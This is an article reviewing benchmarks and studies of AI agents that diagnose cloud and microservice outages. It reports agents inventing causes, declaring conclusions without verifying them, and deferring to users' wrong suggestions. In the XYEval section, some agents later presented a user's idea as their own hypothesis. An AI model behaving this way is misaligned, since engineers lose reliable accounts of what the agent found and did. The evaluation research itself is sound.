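| Trajectories | 100 | 105 | 105 |
| Average share of true causes named | 75.5% | 28.6% | 12.4% |
| Kinds of failure per failed run | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Trajectories with lost conversation history | 0% | 7% | 24% |

The accuracy measure here is recall, the share of true causes that appear in the agent's answer. An agent could name at most three to five components, and wrong ones did not lower its recall. That probably helps explain why a small, fast model reached 75.5% in February, while the best model on ITBench-AA scored 47% in May, although the incidents and the agent software also differed.

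Incorrect verification was the failure that best predicted a wrong answer across the three models. Agents "declare victory", as the article puts it, without checking their conclusion against the system. Gemini 3 Flash often found the right signals but stopped before cross-checking them. Incorrect verification was 52% more common in its failed runs than in its successful ones, though the article may mean 52 percentage points.

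This evidence is weaker than it looks. The article calls incorrect verification fatal in one passage but lists it among the recoverable failures in another, because it also appears in runs that succeed. The label also partly restates the outcome, since an agent that submits a wrong cause as settled has almost by definition verified it badly.

The weaker models failed in more ways at once. In 92% of Kimi K2's failed runs, the model worked out a sensible next step and then ran a different or redundant command. GPT-OSS-120B did this in 94% of its runs and Gemini 3 Flash in 31%. Kimi strayed from the task entirely in about a quarter of its failed runs, often because a tool returned a small error and the model began debugging its own scripts instead of the outage. GPT-OSS-120B sometimes lost track of the alerts it had set out to explain.

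Repetition, however, was mostly harmless. More than 90% of Kimi's successful runs repeated steps, whereas stalled repetition was one of the strongest signs of a wrong answer in the Waterloo experiment. The two labels for repetition cover different behaviour. The Waterloo models restated a plan while working from a fixed list of alerts, but an agent that repeats a query on a changing system may learn whether a service has recovered.

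Sebin and colleagues regard the stronger model's isolated failures as good news because a developer can target them. But these failures are also harder for an on-call engineer to notice. A coherent investigation that skips one check looks like a good diagnosis, while a run that ends with the agent debugging its own scripts is visibly broken.

### SREGym and live clusters

Snapshots give every model the same evidence and make runs easy to repeat. But an agent working from a snapshot cannot restart a service to see what happens, or wait a minute and look again. Clark and colleagues argue that this reduces troubleshooting to sorting through logs and leaves out the skills a benchmark should measure. Their benchmark, SREGym, runs real applications on live Kubernetes clusters and breaks them in 90 ways. The agent first submits a written diagnosis and then tries to repair the system, and software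 checks whether the fault is gone and the service is healthy.

In SREGym, a language model grades the diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions. Three concern where the fault lies, three what kind of fault it is, and three its extent, including whether the diagnosis blames unrelated components. Seven favourable answers are enough to pass. A diagnosis that names the right component but wrongly blames another can therefore pass, whereas ITBench-AA would halve its score. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. With GPT-5.4 as the grader, agreement fell to 85.

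In a second, noisy set of runs, the researchers introduced two random disturbances every five minutes, such as a restart of an unrelated program or a brief network delay. Each disturbance lasted two minutes. The table gives results from the November 2026 version of the paper, in the form quiet / noisy. Of the three agents, only Stratus is built for operations work.

| Agent and model | Diagnosis correct | Repair successful | Both |
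|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 73% / 63% | 76% / 76% | 61% / 54% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70% / 59% | 64% / 62% | 53% / 46% |
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 62% / 52% | 79% / 61% | 55% / 40% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40% / 38% | 40% / 42% | 27% / 27% |

Newer models would probably do better, as they did in the retest by Bi and colleagues, but the effect of noise is the more lasting result. Both sets of runs used the same 90 problems and differed only in the disturbances. The fall of about ten points for three of the four agents is therefore fairly direct evidence that irrelevant anomalies, which production systems have all the time, lead to wrong diagnoses.

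The trajectories suggest that agents named the wrong cause because they settled on the first plausible anomaly and stopped looking. In one problem, a web shop's front end lacked a required setting, but neither Stratus nor Claude Code inspected the front end in any run. Stratus blamed a low memory limit on another service, and Claude Code blamed the tracing software.

In another problem, a service kept crashing because someone had changed the password of the database it depended on. Agents often blamed a memory shortage, even though they had seen that the service could reach the database over the network but could not log in, which points to the password. One agent mentioned the password command several times and still blamed memory.

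### Invented causes and missing knowledge

A failed diagnosis in SREGym may contain a hallucination, or the agent may not have known where to look. Two of the paper's cases show how much these failures can differ.

In the first, a bad setting made programs spend too much time clearing memory. The agent never looked at the setting. It noticed a gap of about 300 milliseconds between two services and reported that a network rule was adding 150 milliseconds in each direction on a specific interface. No such rule existed, but the agent proposed repairs to it. The rule it described belongs to a Linux tool that testers use to slow networks on purpose, so the agent may have been guessing how a benchmark would break a system.

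In the second case, a disk returned intermittent read errors and databases crashed. Stratus, Claude Code and Codex made three attempts each, and in all nine they failed every question about the kind of fault. They saw the real input/output errors but blamed dropped connections, heavy traffic or poor error handling in the application. None suggested examining the disk, a standard step for an engineer. These conclusions were also unsupported, but better knowledge of hardware would help here, whereas it would do little about the invented network rule. The diagnosis rate counts both cases as failures without distinguishing between them.

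Agents sometimes repaired the fault even after a wrong diagnosis. Depending on the agent and the noise, repairs succeeded in 68% to 89% of runs with a correct diagnosis and in 22% to 62% of runs with a wrong one. Some agents recognised a familiar symptom and applied a fix that happened to work. Others saw that the problem persisted, dropped their first explanation and tried again. Without noise, Stratus on Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. On a test cluster the extra attempts only take time, but in production each would change a live system based on a wrong diagnosis.

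### Why scores differ so much between benchmarks

Of SREGym's 90 problems, 34 come from older benchmarks, 43 resemble those, and 13 are new kinds, including hardware faults and overloads that persist after the trigger is gone. In quiet runs, Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired 61% of the problems from older benchmarks and 28% of the new kinds. If the new kinds made up half of the set, the same agent's overall result would fall from 61% to about 47%. The designers chose the mix to be varied and difficult, and it does not reflect how often each fault occurs in real companies. The choice of faults can also change over time. In *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis*, Su, Pial and colleagues (2026) report that a pipeline with no agent passed 80 of 105 diagnoses on a smaller set called SREGym-Lite, but they note that the 21 faults they used are no longer the ones on the leaderboard.

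Two benchmarks from Edge Delta, which sells monitoring software, show how much the choice of test matters. *RCA Bench* tests whether a model finds the root cause, and *Blast Radius Bench* tests whether it can reconstruct the chain of failures. The table lists their results, out of 100, beside the ITBench-AA scores.

| Model | ITBench-AA | RCA Bench | Blast Radius Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56 | 97 | 66 |
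| GPT-5.5 | 46 | 92 | 67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 30 | 93 | 65 |

GPT-6 Astra scored a perfect 100 on RCA Bench and led Blast Radius Bench with 73. None of the benchmark scores is an error rate that a company should expect on its own systems. A buyer could conclude from one column that diagnosis is nearly solved and from another that the best models fail almost half the time.

Testing on real incidents avoids the problem of artificial faults. Datadog, another monitoring company, tests its own agent by replaying saved telemetry from incidents that hundreds of its internal teams helped collect and label. Few companies could publish such data, and a replay includes only the telemetry that was saved.

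### CloudIR-Bench and causes that only sound right

Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) built *CloudIR-Bench* from 950 public reports of real incidents, which Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian published after outages. They removed sentences that gave away the cause, then gave eight models each report's title and a short summary of what customers experienced, and asked for the cause. The models had no telemetry or tools, so the benchmark tests language models, not full operations agents.

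The researchers checked 375 of the answers by hand, covering 125 incidents and three models (GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1). They judged 99 correct, or 26.4%, and only seven of those matched the real cause precisely. Of the 276 wrong answers, they attributed 84 to hallucination, 73 to faulty reasoning and 103 to other errors. In the remaining 16, the model declined to name a cause.

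The last number matters most, because a customer-level summary often does not contain enough information to identify the cause. The sensible reply is then that the cause can't be determined from the summary, but the models gave such a reply in about 4% of cases. These models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones may be more cautious, but nobody has yet repeated the check with them. When the same three models proposed repairs, hallucination accounted for 177 of 278 wrong answers.

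The usual automatic scores hid most of this. Earlier studies of incident reports graded answers by their similarity to the official text, counting shared words or using BERTScore, which compares word meanings. In one incident, a configuration change in a load balancer, the software that spreads traffic across servers, stopped customers from attaching files to support requests. A model answered that file upload had failed, "likely due to an issue with the backend service, API, or database". This answer scored well despite naming the wrong cause.

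Tran and colleagues explain that official causes tend to have the form "A happened because of B". The summary already gives the model A, so an answer that repeats A shares many words with the official text even if its B is invented. The three hand-checked models averaged BERTScores between 79 and 82 out of 100 on each company's incidents, while people judged about a quarter of their answers correct.

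## Studies of whether a diagnosis rests on evidence

The answers in CloudIR-Bench often sounded right but named the wrong cause. An agent can also name the right cause without finding evidence for it, as when it reads only the alert in the checkout incident and guesses that the disk is full. A benchmark that scores only the final answer would mark this guess correct. But the agent would have given the same answer if the disk had been fine, so the engineer can't tell from the answer alone whether the disk is full.

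### Correct answers that are lucky guesses

Many tests make it too easy to guess the right diagnosis. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025) reports that in most cases in older public datasets, the faulty service also shows the most prominent symptom. An agent that simply blames that service will often be right without tracing the fault. Some tests also supply a list of permitted answers, which makes a correct guess even more likely.

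Researchers can detect lucky guesses only if they know which evidence connects the symptom to the cause. If the fault was injected, they can work out which components it passed through and compare that path with the queries the agent made.

*DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026) does this for data pipelines, the programs that turn raw records into figures such as daily revenue. In its example, a dashboard shows revenue of $124 million when the true figure is $127 million, and no program reports an error. The dates in a table of exchange rates have shifted, so payments use the previous day's rate. Two agents blame that table. One has inspected the rates and the payments and followed the calculation to the dashboard, while the other has read only the dashboard figure and a log.

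DataTrace counts a correct answer as a lucky guess if the agent inspected fewer than half of the components on the accepted path. In the checkout incident, an agent that inspected only the checkout service has covered one of the path's three components, so the answer "the disk is full" would be a lucky guess. If the agent also inspected the database, it has covered two of the three, and the same answer would count as grounded even if the agent never queried the disk.

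On average, seven proprietary models found the right cause in 48% of DataTrace cases, and 18% of a model's correct answers counted as lucky guesses. The measure can miss guesses, because an agent may open a table without using what was in it. It can also mislabel an answer as a guess when the agent had good evidence from elsewhere, because the benchmark accepts only one path per case.

A stricter test also checks whether the agent read the evidence correctly. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) attaches 661 checkpoints to 103 injected faults. Nearly all the checkpoints specify a numeric condition, so mentioning the right metric is not enough to pass them. In the checkout incident, such a checkpoint would fail an agent that opened the disk metric, saw 100% and called it "stable".

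### Scoring the propagation path

*Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this kind. It collected 5,000 trajectories from 500 faults injected into TrainTicket, a demonstration ticket-booking application. It compared nine agent frameworks, which are the software that controls what a model sees and when it can query. Four were general-purpose research or coding agents, and five were built for diagnosis. All nine ran on Qwen 3.5 Plus, and one, ThinkDepth.ai, also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

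The benchmark recorded only the root causes, so the researchers reconstructed the propagation paths. For each fault, they compared telemetry from before and after the injection and used a map of which services call each other. They included a link between two services only if abnormal traces, metrics or logs supported it. Two reviewers then accepted or rejected each path and agreed on 97.4% of them. Cohen's kappa was only 0.59 because each reviewer accepted about 97% of the paths, so they would have agreed on about 94% by chance. The reviewers were also judging finished drafts, which makes agreement more likely than if each had drawn the paths independently.

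At the end of a run, the agent reported a root cause and a propagation path. V is the set of components in the agent's path, and E is the set of its directed links. V* and E* are the corresponding sets for the true path. Vertical bars denote the number of items in a set.

- Node F1 = 2 × |V ∩ V*| / (|V| + |V*|)
- Edge F1 = 2 × |E ∩ E*| / (|E| + |E*|)

Both scores run from 0, for no overlap, to 1, for a perfect match. The true path in the checkout incident is disk → database → checkout, with three components and two links. (Lu and colleagues use whole services as components, but counting the disk separately makes the example clearer.)

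| Path the agent reports | Root cause | Node F1 | Edge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| disk → database → checkout | Right | 1 | 1 |
| disk → checkout → database | Right | 1 | 0 |
| disk → checkout | Right | 0.8 | 0 |
| release → database → checkout | Wrong | 0.67 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the agent finds every component but believes that checkout overloaded the database, which is backwards. In the third, it names two components, both on the true path, so node F1 is 2 × 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.8. Its only link is not on the true path, so edge F1 is 2 × 0 / (1 + 2) = 0. Leaving out one component in the middle of a path breaks the links on both sides, so edge F1 tends to be lower than node F1 even when the agent's mistake is small. In the last row, the agent wrongly blames the release but still gets an edge F1 of 0.5, so edge F1 can't replace a check of the root cause.

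### Right service, wrong links

The table shows six of the ten combinations that Lu and colleagues tested.

| Framework and model | Root cause right | Node F1 when right | Edge F1 when right | Edge F1 when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThinkDepth.ai, Sonnet 4.6 | 90.0% | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Claude Code, Qwen 3.5 Plus | 79.6% | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| ThinkDepth.ai, Qwen 3.5 Plus | 79.2% | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
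| TaskWeaver, Qwen 3.5 Plus | 65.2% | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| OpenRCA agent, Qwen 3.5 Plus | 46.6% | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| mABC, Qwen 3.5 Plus | 42.6% | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Even when agents found the right cause, they got many of the links wrong. Replacing Qwen with Sonnet raised ThinkDepth.ai's accuracy by 10.8 percentage points but barely changed its edge F1 in correct runs. The edge F1 comparison may understate the improvement, because Sonnet's correct runs included cases that Qwen failed, which were probably harder to reconstruct.

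Sonnet's advantage over Qwen was largest when the path from the fault to the alarm was long. With Qwen, ThinkDepth.ai's accuracy fell from 85.5% at two steps to 57.1% at five. With Sonnet, it fell only from 88.2% to 85.7%. Judging from the percentages, only 21 cases seem to have had five-step paths, so the five-step figures are rough.

More recent models also seem better at naming causes than at reconstructing paths, judging by their scores on Edge Delta's two benchmarks, although the benchmarks use different incidents.

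All four general-purpose frameworks beat all five built for diagnosis, much as the free loops beat the published diagnosis agents in the retest by Bi and colleagues. The best three also cost more, about 20 cents per case on Qwen compared with 1 to 13 cents for the diagnosis frameworks, so some of their advantage may come from longer investigations.

The reported path is imperfect evidence that a diagnosis is grounded, because an agent can fill in links it never checked. It may know from its training data which TrainTicket services call each other. The researchers therefore also examined what agents did during their runs.

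### What successful investigations did

This part of the study covers the four general-purpose frameworks, which all queried the telemetry in SQL. For each round of an investigation, the researchers recorded whether the agent had reached a service on the true path and whether it acted on relevant evidence from the round before.

Successful runs more often went back to query services on the path again, while failed runs left the path and came back to it. Some of this difference is unavoidable, since an agent can hardly find the cause without reaching the path. How agents used their evidence is more informative. Successful runs more often followed up on what they had just retrieved, and failed runs more often got empty results. Sonnet acted at least partly on relevant evidence from the previous round in 54.3% of rounds, compared with 24.9% for Qwen.

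Both models began with a broad search for errors and slow services. Sonnet then usually queried the resources of particular services, such as memory or disk. It made such a query in 82.8% of its runs, compared with 16.6% for Qwen, which tended to keep following traces and searching logs. In the checkout incident, an agent that kept following slow requests would reach the database but might never see the full disk.

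The accuracy figures fit this explanation. Sonnet found 94% of resource faults and Qwen 75%, but the two were nearly equal on faults in web requests, at 87% and 88%. Traces and logs contain most of what an agent needs to diagnose a faulty web request, so Qwen's narrower search did little to lower its accuracy on those faults.

Claude Code's failed runs also lasted longer, averaging 63 rounds compared with 51 for successful runs. This is better evidence than the ITBench-AA comparison of different models, because the framework and model stay the same. But harder faults probably take longer and fail more often, so the extra rounds may not have caused the errors.

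### Evidence omitted, evidence misread and reasoning without support

To explain the wrong diagnoses, Lu and colleagues read all 154 failed runs of ThinkDepth.ai, 50 on Sonnet and 104 on Qwen. They compared each run with the evidence an investigator would need for that type of fault. Their list has 12 types of failure, compared with 16 in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, and groups them by what happened to the decisive evidence. Two researchers independently labeled every run and chose exactly the same types of failure in 144 of the 154.

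The examples below apply the definitions to the checkout incident. The percentages are shares of each model's failed runs, and a run can have several failures.

| Family | Failure | Example | Sonnet | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted | No healthy baseline | Doesn't check how slow checkout was before the incident | 26% | 52% |
| Omitted | Link not tested | Never examines the calls from checkout to the database | 54% | 68% |
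| Omitted | Resource not checked | Never queries the database's disk | 34% | 64% |
| Omitted | No comparison with peers | Doesn't notice that other services are equally slow | 2% | 25% |
| Omitted | Too little detail | Blames "the database" without finding which copy failed | 18% | 16% |
| Omitted | Order not checked | Never compares the release time with the first disk error | 4% | 9% |
| Misread | Silence taken for health | Clears the database because a metric is missing | 30% | 44% |
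| Misread | Loudest signal blamed | Blames checkout because it has the most errors | 42% | 33% |
| Misread | Telemetry misunderstood | Reads time spent waiting for the database as slow checkout code | 86% | 62% |
| Unsupported | Anchoring | Keeps blaming the release after the traces point to the database | 28% | 35% |
| Unsupported | Cause outside the allowed list | Reports a kind of fault that is not among the options | 82% | 20% |
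| Unsupported | Giving up on a source | Stops looking at disk metrics after one empty result | 0% | 13% |

Qwen mostly failed because it did not collect evidence, and Sonnet mostly because it misread evidence it had. Sonnet also invented causes outside the allowed list in 41 of its 50 failed runs, compared with 21 of Qwen's 104. The researchers suggest that Sonnet's strength at proposing new explanations sometimes leads it to hallucinate. Comparing only failed runs exaggerates the difference between the models, because Sonnet had fewer failures. Across all runs, Sonnet invented causes in at least 8% and Qwen in at least 4%. These figures are minimums because the analysis did not cover correct runs.

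When the possible faults are on a fixed list, software can easily detect this kind of invention by rejecting any answer that is not on the list. Production systems rarely have a complete list, so an invented cause may look like an ordinary diagnosis, and rejecting every unlisted cause would also reject real faults that nobody anticipated.

Some agents made a different mistake by abandoning a source of evidence after an empty result. An empty result may mean that nothing happened, but it may also mean that the agent misspelled a service's name or searched the wrong ten-minute window. These agents continued as if the question were settled, without finding out which was true. This happened in 13 of Qwen's failed runs and in none of Sonnet's.

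The researchers also applied their list to 57 faults in another demonstration application, using six frameworks and two models, for a total of 684 runs. In 15.1% of the runs, the agent abandoned a source after an error or an empty result. Correct runs had an average of 0.71 of the listed kinds of failure, compared with 3.29 for wrong runs, so some agents reached the right answer despite skipping checks or misreading data. Lu and colleagues later used the list to design DiagGuard, a defence that adds checks to an existing agent.

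One of their cases resembles the checkout incident. A disk fault in a database's storage slowed requests elsewhere in an online shop. ThinkDepth.ai, running on the Doubao model, never examined the storage and instead blamed an advertising service that was always noisy. The researchers found six of the listed failures in that run, including blaming the loudest signal and giving up on a source.

### How many correct diagnoses lack support

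Other benchmarks also separate correct answers from supported ones, but they differ in how much evidence they require. *OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 335 failures and over 68 gigabytes of telemetry, but labels only the root causes. Its successor, *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), has 500 cases with labelled propagation paths. The researchers label each path by starting from the injected fault and verifying each effect in turn, rather than working backwards from the symptom.

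Across 11 models, the average results were as follows:

- The agent named exactly the right set of root causes in 20.7% of cases.
- It named at least one correct root-cause service in 76.0% of cases.
- It also connected that service to the symptom by a verified path in 61.5% of cases.

The last two figures are percentages of cases, although Lu and colleagues cite them as percentages of agents. The gap between the two figures means that about 19% of the answers that named a correct service had no valid path to support it. The 76.0% figure comes from a lenient measure, because an agent that names several services has more chances of including a right one. This may explain part of the drop to 20.7% when the whole answer has to be exact.

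*Cloud-OpsBench* demands more complete evidence. It has 754 cases covering 57 types of fault, and each case lists the facts that an investigation should establish. In one, customers can't reach a currency service in a web shop. Kubernetes sends a service's traffic to copies of a program that carry certain labels, and this service requires a label that its copies lack. A complete investigation establishes three facts:

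1. The service has no copies to send traffic to.
2. It requires a particular label.
3. The copies don't have that label.

One configuration file shows both the second and third facts, so reading it also counts. An agent that establishes only the first two facts can still name the right fault. It scores 0.75 for coverage but fails the test of complete evidence.

GPT-5 identified the correct component and fault in 68% of cases on each of the benchmark's two applications. Its evidence was incomplete for 49% of these correct diagnoses on one application and 43% on the other (33.1% and 29.4% of all cases). These shares are far higher than those in DataTrace and OpenRCA 2.0.

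Some of these correct answers are reasonable inferences rather than lucky guesses. An agent that finds a service with no available copies and an unusual label requirement has good reason to suspect the label, as an experienced engineer might. But the engineer would normally check the copies before changing anything, and the agent did not. The number of correct answers that count as unsupported therefore depends heavily on how much checking a benchmark requires.

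Qwen3-14B, a smaller model, collected complete evidence but gave the wrong diagnosis in 21.7% and 18.1% of cases, compared with 3.9% and 1.5% for GPT-5. Qwen3-14B was right with incomplete evidence in only 9.2% and 3.9% of cases. Requiring more queries before an answer might help with GPT-5's early stopping, but it would do little for a model that already has the evidence and draws the wrong conclusion.

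### One agent on five models

Kim and colleagues asked whether such failures come from the model or from the software around it. They tested the agent supplied with OpenRCA, in which a controller plans the investigation and an executor writes and runs the code. They ran it with five models on all 335 failure cases in the benchmark, 1,675 runs in total. Only 3.9% to 12.5% of diagnoses were fully correct, depending on the model. Newer models do better, and LLM Stats, which tracks benchmark results, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 34.9% on OpenRCA.

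Claude Opus 4.5 answered yes-or-no questions about each run, and the researchers verified its classifications. These were the most common reasoning failures:

| Failure | All runs | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted the data | 71.2% | 67% to 80% |
| Skipped a relevant metric or component | 63.9% | 54% to 74% |
| Mistook a symptom for the cause | 39.9% | 34% to 45% |

Some agents examined only processor metrics and never queried the network, although the prompt listed both. Because the rates were high for every model, Kim and colleagues blame the shared framework. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they did not test a second framework. All five models may have the same weakness, or the dataset may be hard to interpret.

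Lu and colleagues made that comparison with six frameworks and two models. They scored how similar the mix of failures was, with 1 meaning identical proportions. The average was 0.95 for the same framework on different models and 0.77 for different frameworks, so the framework seems to influence which failures occur. But the model matters too, because replacing Qwen with Sonnet produced the 10.8-point gain.

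Kim and colleagues also tried to correct the agent's mistakes with better prompts, testing Claude Sonnet 4 on 70 failures from a bank's systems. When the prompt required a hypothesis for every kind of metric, the agent searched more widely but misinterpreted the data about as often. Another prompt described the common mistakes and included instructions to avoid them. The agent acknowledged these warnings in its reasoning but still made the same mistakes.

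Changing how the two parts of the agent communicated worked somewhat better. The executor had been sending the controller only a written summary. When it also sent its code and full output, communication errors fell by up to 15 percentage points. Fully correct diagnoses rose from 0 to 2 for GPT-5 mini and from 1 to 3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, apparently out of 41 cases each. These numbers are too small to show that accuracy improved.

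### When the telemetry does not identify the cause

Some of OpenRCA's difficulty comes from its data. Agents looked at the wrong time period in 23.3% of the runs by Kim and colleagues, mainly because of mismatched time zones in the dataset. In other cases, the telemetry may not identify the labelled cause. Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn’t Root Cause Analysis* describes a failure in a bank's computer system in which the injected fault was high disk use on one server. Thirteen components behaved abnormally, many of them more so than that server, which didn't appear in the traces. Traversal sells a product in this field and may benefit from discrediting the benchmark, but the example is specific enough for others to check.

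Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, tried to separate errors caused by bad reasoning from those caused by ambiguous data. They examined an agent's diagnoses of 70 failures in an online marketplace from OpenRCA. A second agent, also running on GPT-5.2, received the correct answer and looked for a chain of evidence leading to it. They classed an error as a reasoning gap if this agent found the necessary signal, and as data ambiguity if no available source contained it. They classified errors in the component, the type of fault and the starting time separately.

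In the checkout incident, the second agent would find the disk at 100% from 13:52, so the first agent's error in blaming the release would count as a reasoning gap. If the disk metric and the database's log were both missing, the same error would count as data ambiguity. The method can misclassify cases in between, such as when two disks fill in the same minute and only one causes the outage. An agent that already knows the answer can build a convincing case for the right disk, even if the evidence supports the other equally well. The method would then classify the error as a reasoning gap, so its count of ambiguous cases is a minimum.

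Ambiguity and errors were both most common when the agent had to name the type of fault. Two engineers checked a sample of 30 classifications. Their agreement with the automatic labels was 0.70 and 0.92 on Cohen's kappa, compared with 0.63 between the two engineers. They also knew the correct answers, so their check could miss the same errors as the automatic labeling.

Gopal and Krishnan also traced one group of errors to the agent's instructions. The agent received 30 minutes of telemetry and had to follow a five-step procedure that told it to prefer the component with the earliest anomaly. This rule is sensible because causes precede their effects, and in the checkout incident it would favour the disk over the release. But the agent often placed the start of the fault exactly at the edge of the 30-minute window, where no injected fault could have started. In the 70 failures, 44% of its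 predicted start times were at an edge. Without the procedure, the figure was 24%.

A test on 78 failures from a second copy of the marketplace isolated the rule. The researchers deleted only the preference for the earliest anomaly and kept the rest of the procedure:

| | With the rule | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted starts at the edge of the window | 53% | 15% |
| Median error in the starting time | 700 seconds | 34 seconds |
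| Cases fully solved | 11 | 19 |

Their explanation is that OpenRCA's faults follow one another closely, so the first minutes of a window often contain leftovers from the previous fault, and an agent that prefers the earliest anomaly picks the wrong incident. They did not test this explanation, and the results without the rule come from a single run. The change in starting times is large, but the gain of eight solved cases is less certain. Removing the whole procedure solved 22 cases, and even that gain did not remain statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

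A larger gain came from telling the agent how to interpret the telemetry. Gopal and Krishnan used their audits of the first marketplace to write rules for telling faults apart by their signals, then gave the rules to the agent on the second marketplace. It solved 28 of the 78 cases instead of 11, and this result did hold after the correction. The agent had the same telemetry in both conditions, so the additional cases could be solved from the data it already had. But the rules came from failures with known answers on a nearly identical system, and a company with few documented incidents would not have such examples.

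## Experiments in which a person suggests the wrong cause

The agents in those studies investigated alone. During an outage, an agent often works with an engineer who already has a theory, like the one who suspects the 13:58 release in the checkout incident. So far, researchers have tested the effect of such theories mostly in chatbots, coding agents and the diagnosis of machinery faults.

### Why models tend to agree with people

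Companies train chat models partly on human approval. People pick the answers they prefer, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the chat model until its answers score well with the second model. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) explains that both the people and the second model give higher ratings to answers that affirm the user, so the training rewards agreement even when the user is wrong. According to *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (Marozzo and Liò, 2026), Ethan Perez and colleagues showed in 2022 that larger models may conform to a user's preferred answer, and Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in the leading assistants of 2023.

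Shapira and colleagues think the desire for approval explains less than this history suggests. They tested four models from 2026 on multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, and added a claim in favour of a wrong option. The models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, but they followed experts, reference works and tool results far more often than they followed the user. In some runs, the researchers also told the models that only an independent grader would see the answer. A model that agrees to please the user should then stop agreeing, but the wrong claim had about the same effect.

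On this view, sycophancy is largely a useful ability misapplied, since a model should revise its answer when it receives new information. In diagnosis, the question is then how much weight the model should give an engineer's claim.

### How much an engineer's hunch should count

Suppose the checkout incident has five possible causes, all equally likely at first. The team knows from past incidents that this engineer names the true cause 60% of the time and each of the four wrong ones 10% of the time. This time, she names the release as the cause.

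Bayes' rule multiplies each cause's starting probability by the probability of her answer if that cause were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The release gets 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, and each of the other four causes gets 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The total is 0.20, so the probability that the release is the cause rises to 0.12 / 0.20 = 60%.

The agent then finds a disk error that is 20 times as likely if the full disk is the cause as under any other cause. Multiplying the full disk's 10% by 20 and then rescaling all the figures gives the last row of the table.

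| | Release | Full disk | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| After the engineer names the release | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| After the agent finds the disk error | 21% | 69% | 3% |

Without the engineer's hunch, the disk error would have raised the probability of a full disk to 83%. The hunch lowers that figure, but a full disk is still clearly the most likely cause. A sycophantic agent that has read the same error continues to rank the release first. That ranking would be right only if the engineer named the true cause more than 83% of the time, so the agent is in effect treating her as much more reliable than she is.

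Repetition can cause the same mistake. If the engineer says "I'm sure it's the release" again without having learned anything new, the probabilities should not change. An agent that counts her second message as a new opinion multiplies the release's odds by six again and ends with the release at 61% and the disk at 34%. A second engineer who reached the same view independently would justify that result.

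The example assumes that she had not seen the disk error when she named the release. If she had seen it and dismissed it, she may know something about that disk, and the agent should ask her. The 60% is invented, but a team could estimate its own figure by comparing the first suspicion in each incident's chat with the cause in the later write-up.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, use Bayes' rule in a similar way to measure sycophancy. They ask a model for its probabilities before and after it sees a piece of evidence, calculate what the second figure should have been, and record the difference. They then add an opinion, attributed either to an unnamed third party or to the user. If the model shifts more when the opinion is the user's, they count the extra shift as sycophancy. Further training that rewarded consistent updating reduced both sycophancy and the errors in the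 probabilities. The tasks were forecasting how conversations end and judging whether actions are moral or culturally acceptable, which are very different from diagnosing a server.

An agent can also mislead the engineer without giving her hunch too much weight. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers a chatbot that picks examples to fit the user's hypothesis. Even a perfectly rational user becomes more confident in the hypothesis if she assumes the examples are a fair sample. In the checkout incident, an agent might answer "can you confirm?" with a list of the release's code changes and the errors that followed the release. Every item would be true, but the engineer would be wrong to count any of them as independent support, because the agent chose them to fit her hunch.

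### Wrong suggestions to agents that can check

Unlike a chatbot, an operations agent can query the system to check whether a suggestion is true. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested whether agents do this by adding a plausible but wrong suggestion to each task in six existing benchmarks. The closest to operations work is Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks that includes system administration. A language model that had the correct solution wrote one or two sentences pointing to a wrong setting, cause or command option, such as "I think you need to update sshd_config". Agents were free to ignore the suggestions, which were never orders.

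The table shows the share of Terminal-Bench tasks each agent solved. The last two columns show the change relative to the original score, first with no defence and then with a general warning in the agent's instructions that users may ask about the wrong thing.

| Model | No suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Change | Change with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 36% | −47% | −18% |
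| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69% | 45% | −34% | −16% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77% | 58% | −24% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 67% | 54% | −20% | +2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68% | 62% | −9% | not tested |

Each Gemini model wrote its own misleading suggestions, while Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote those for the other two models, so the ranking of the models is rough. The drops are still strong evidence that two sentences from a user can change what an agent does. The warning removed the drop for the newest Gemini model on this benchmark, but only reduced it from 10.5% to 9.3% when the same model repaired bugs in real software projects.

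Wu and colleagues found that in failed runs, agents usually complied early. Most often they accepted the suggestion as fact without examining it, though some voiced doubts and complied anyway. Some agents later described the user's idea as their own hypothesis. A reader of such a trajectory would mistake the error for ordinary anchoring, which is another reason to rerun the agent without the suggestion.

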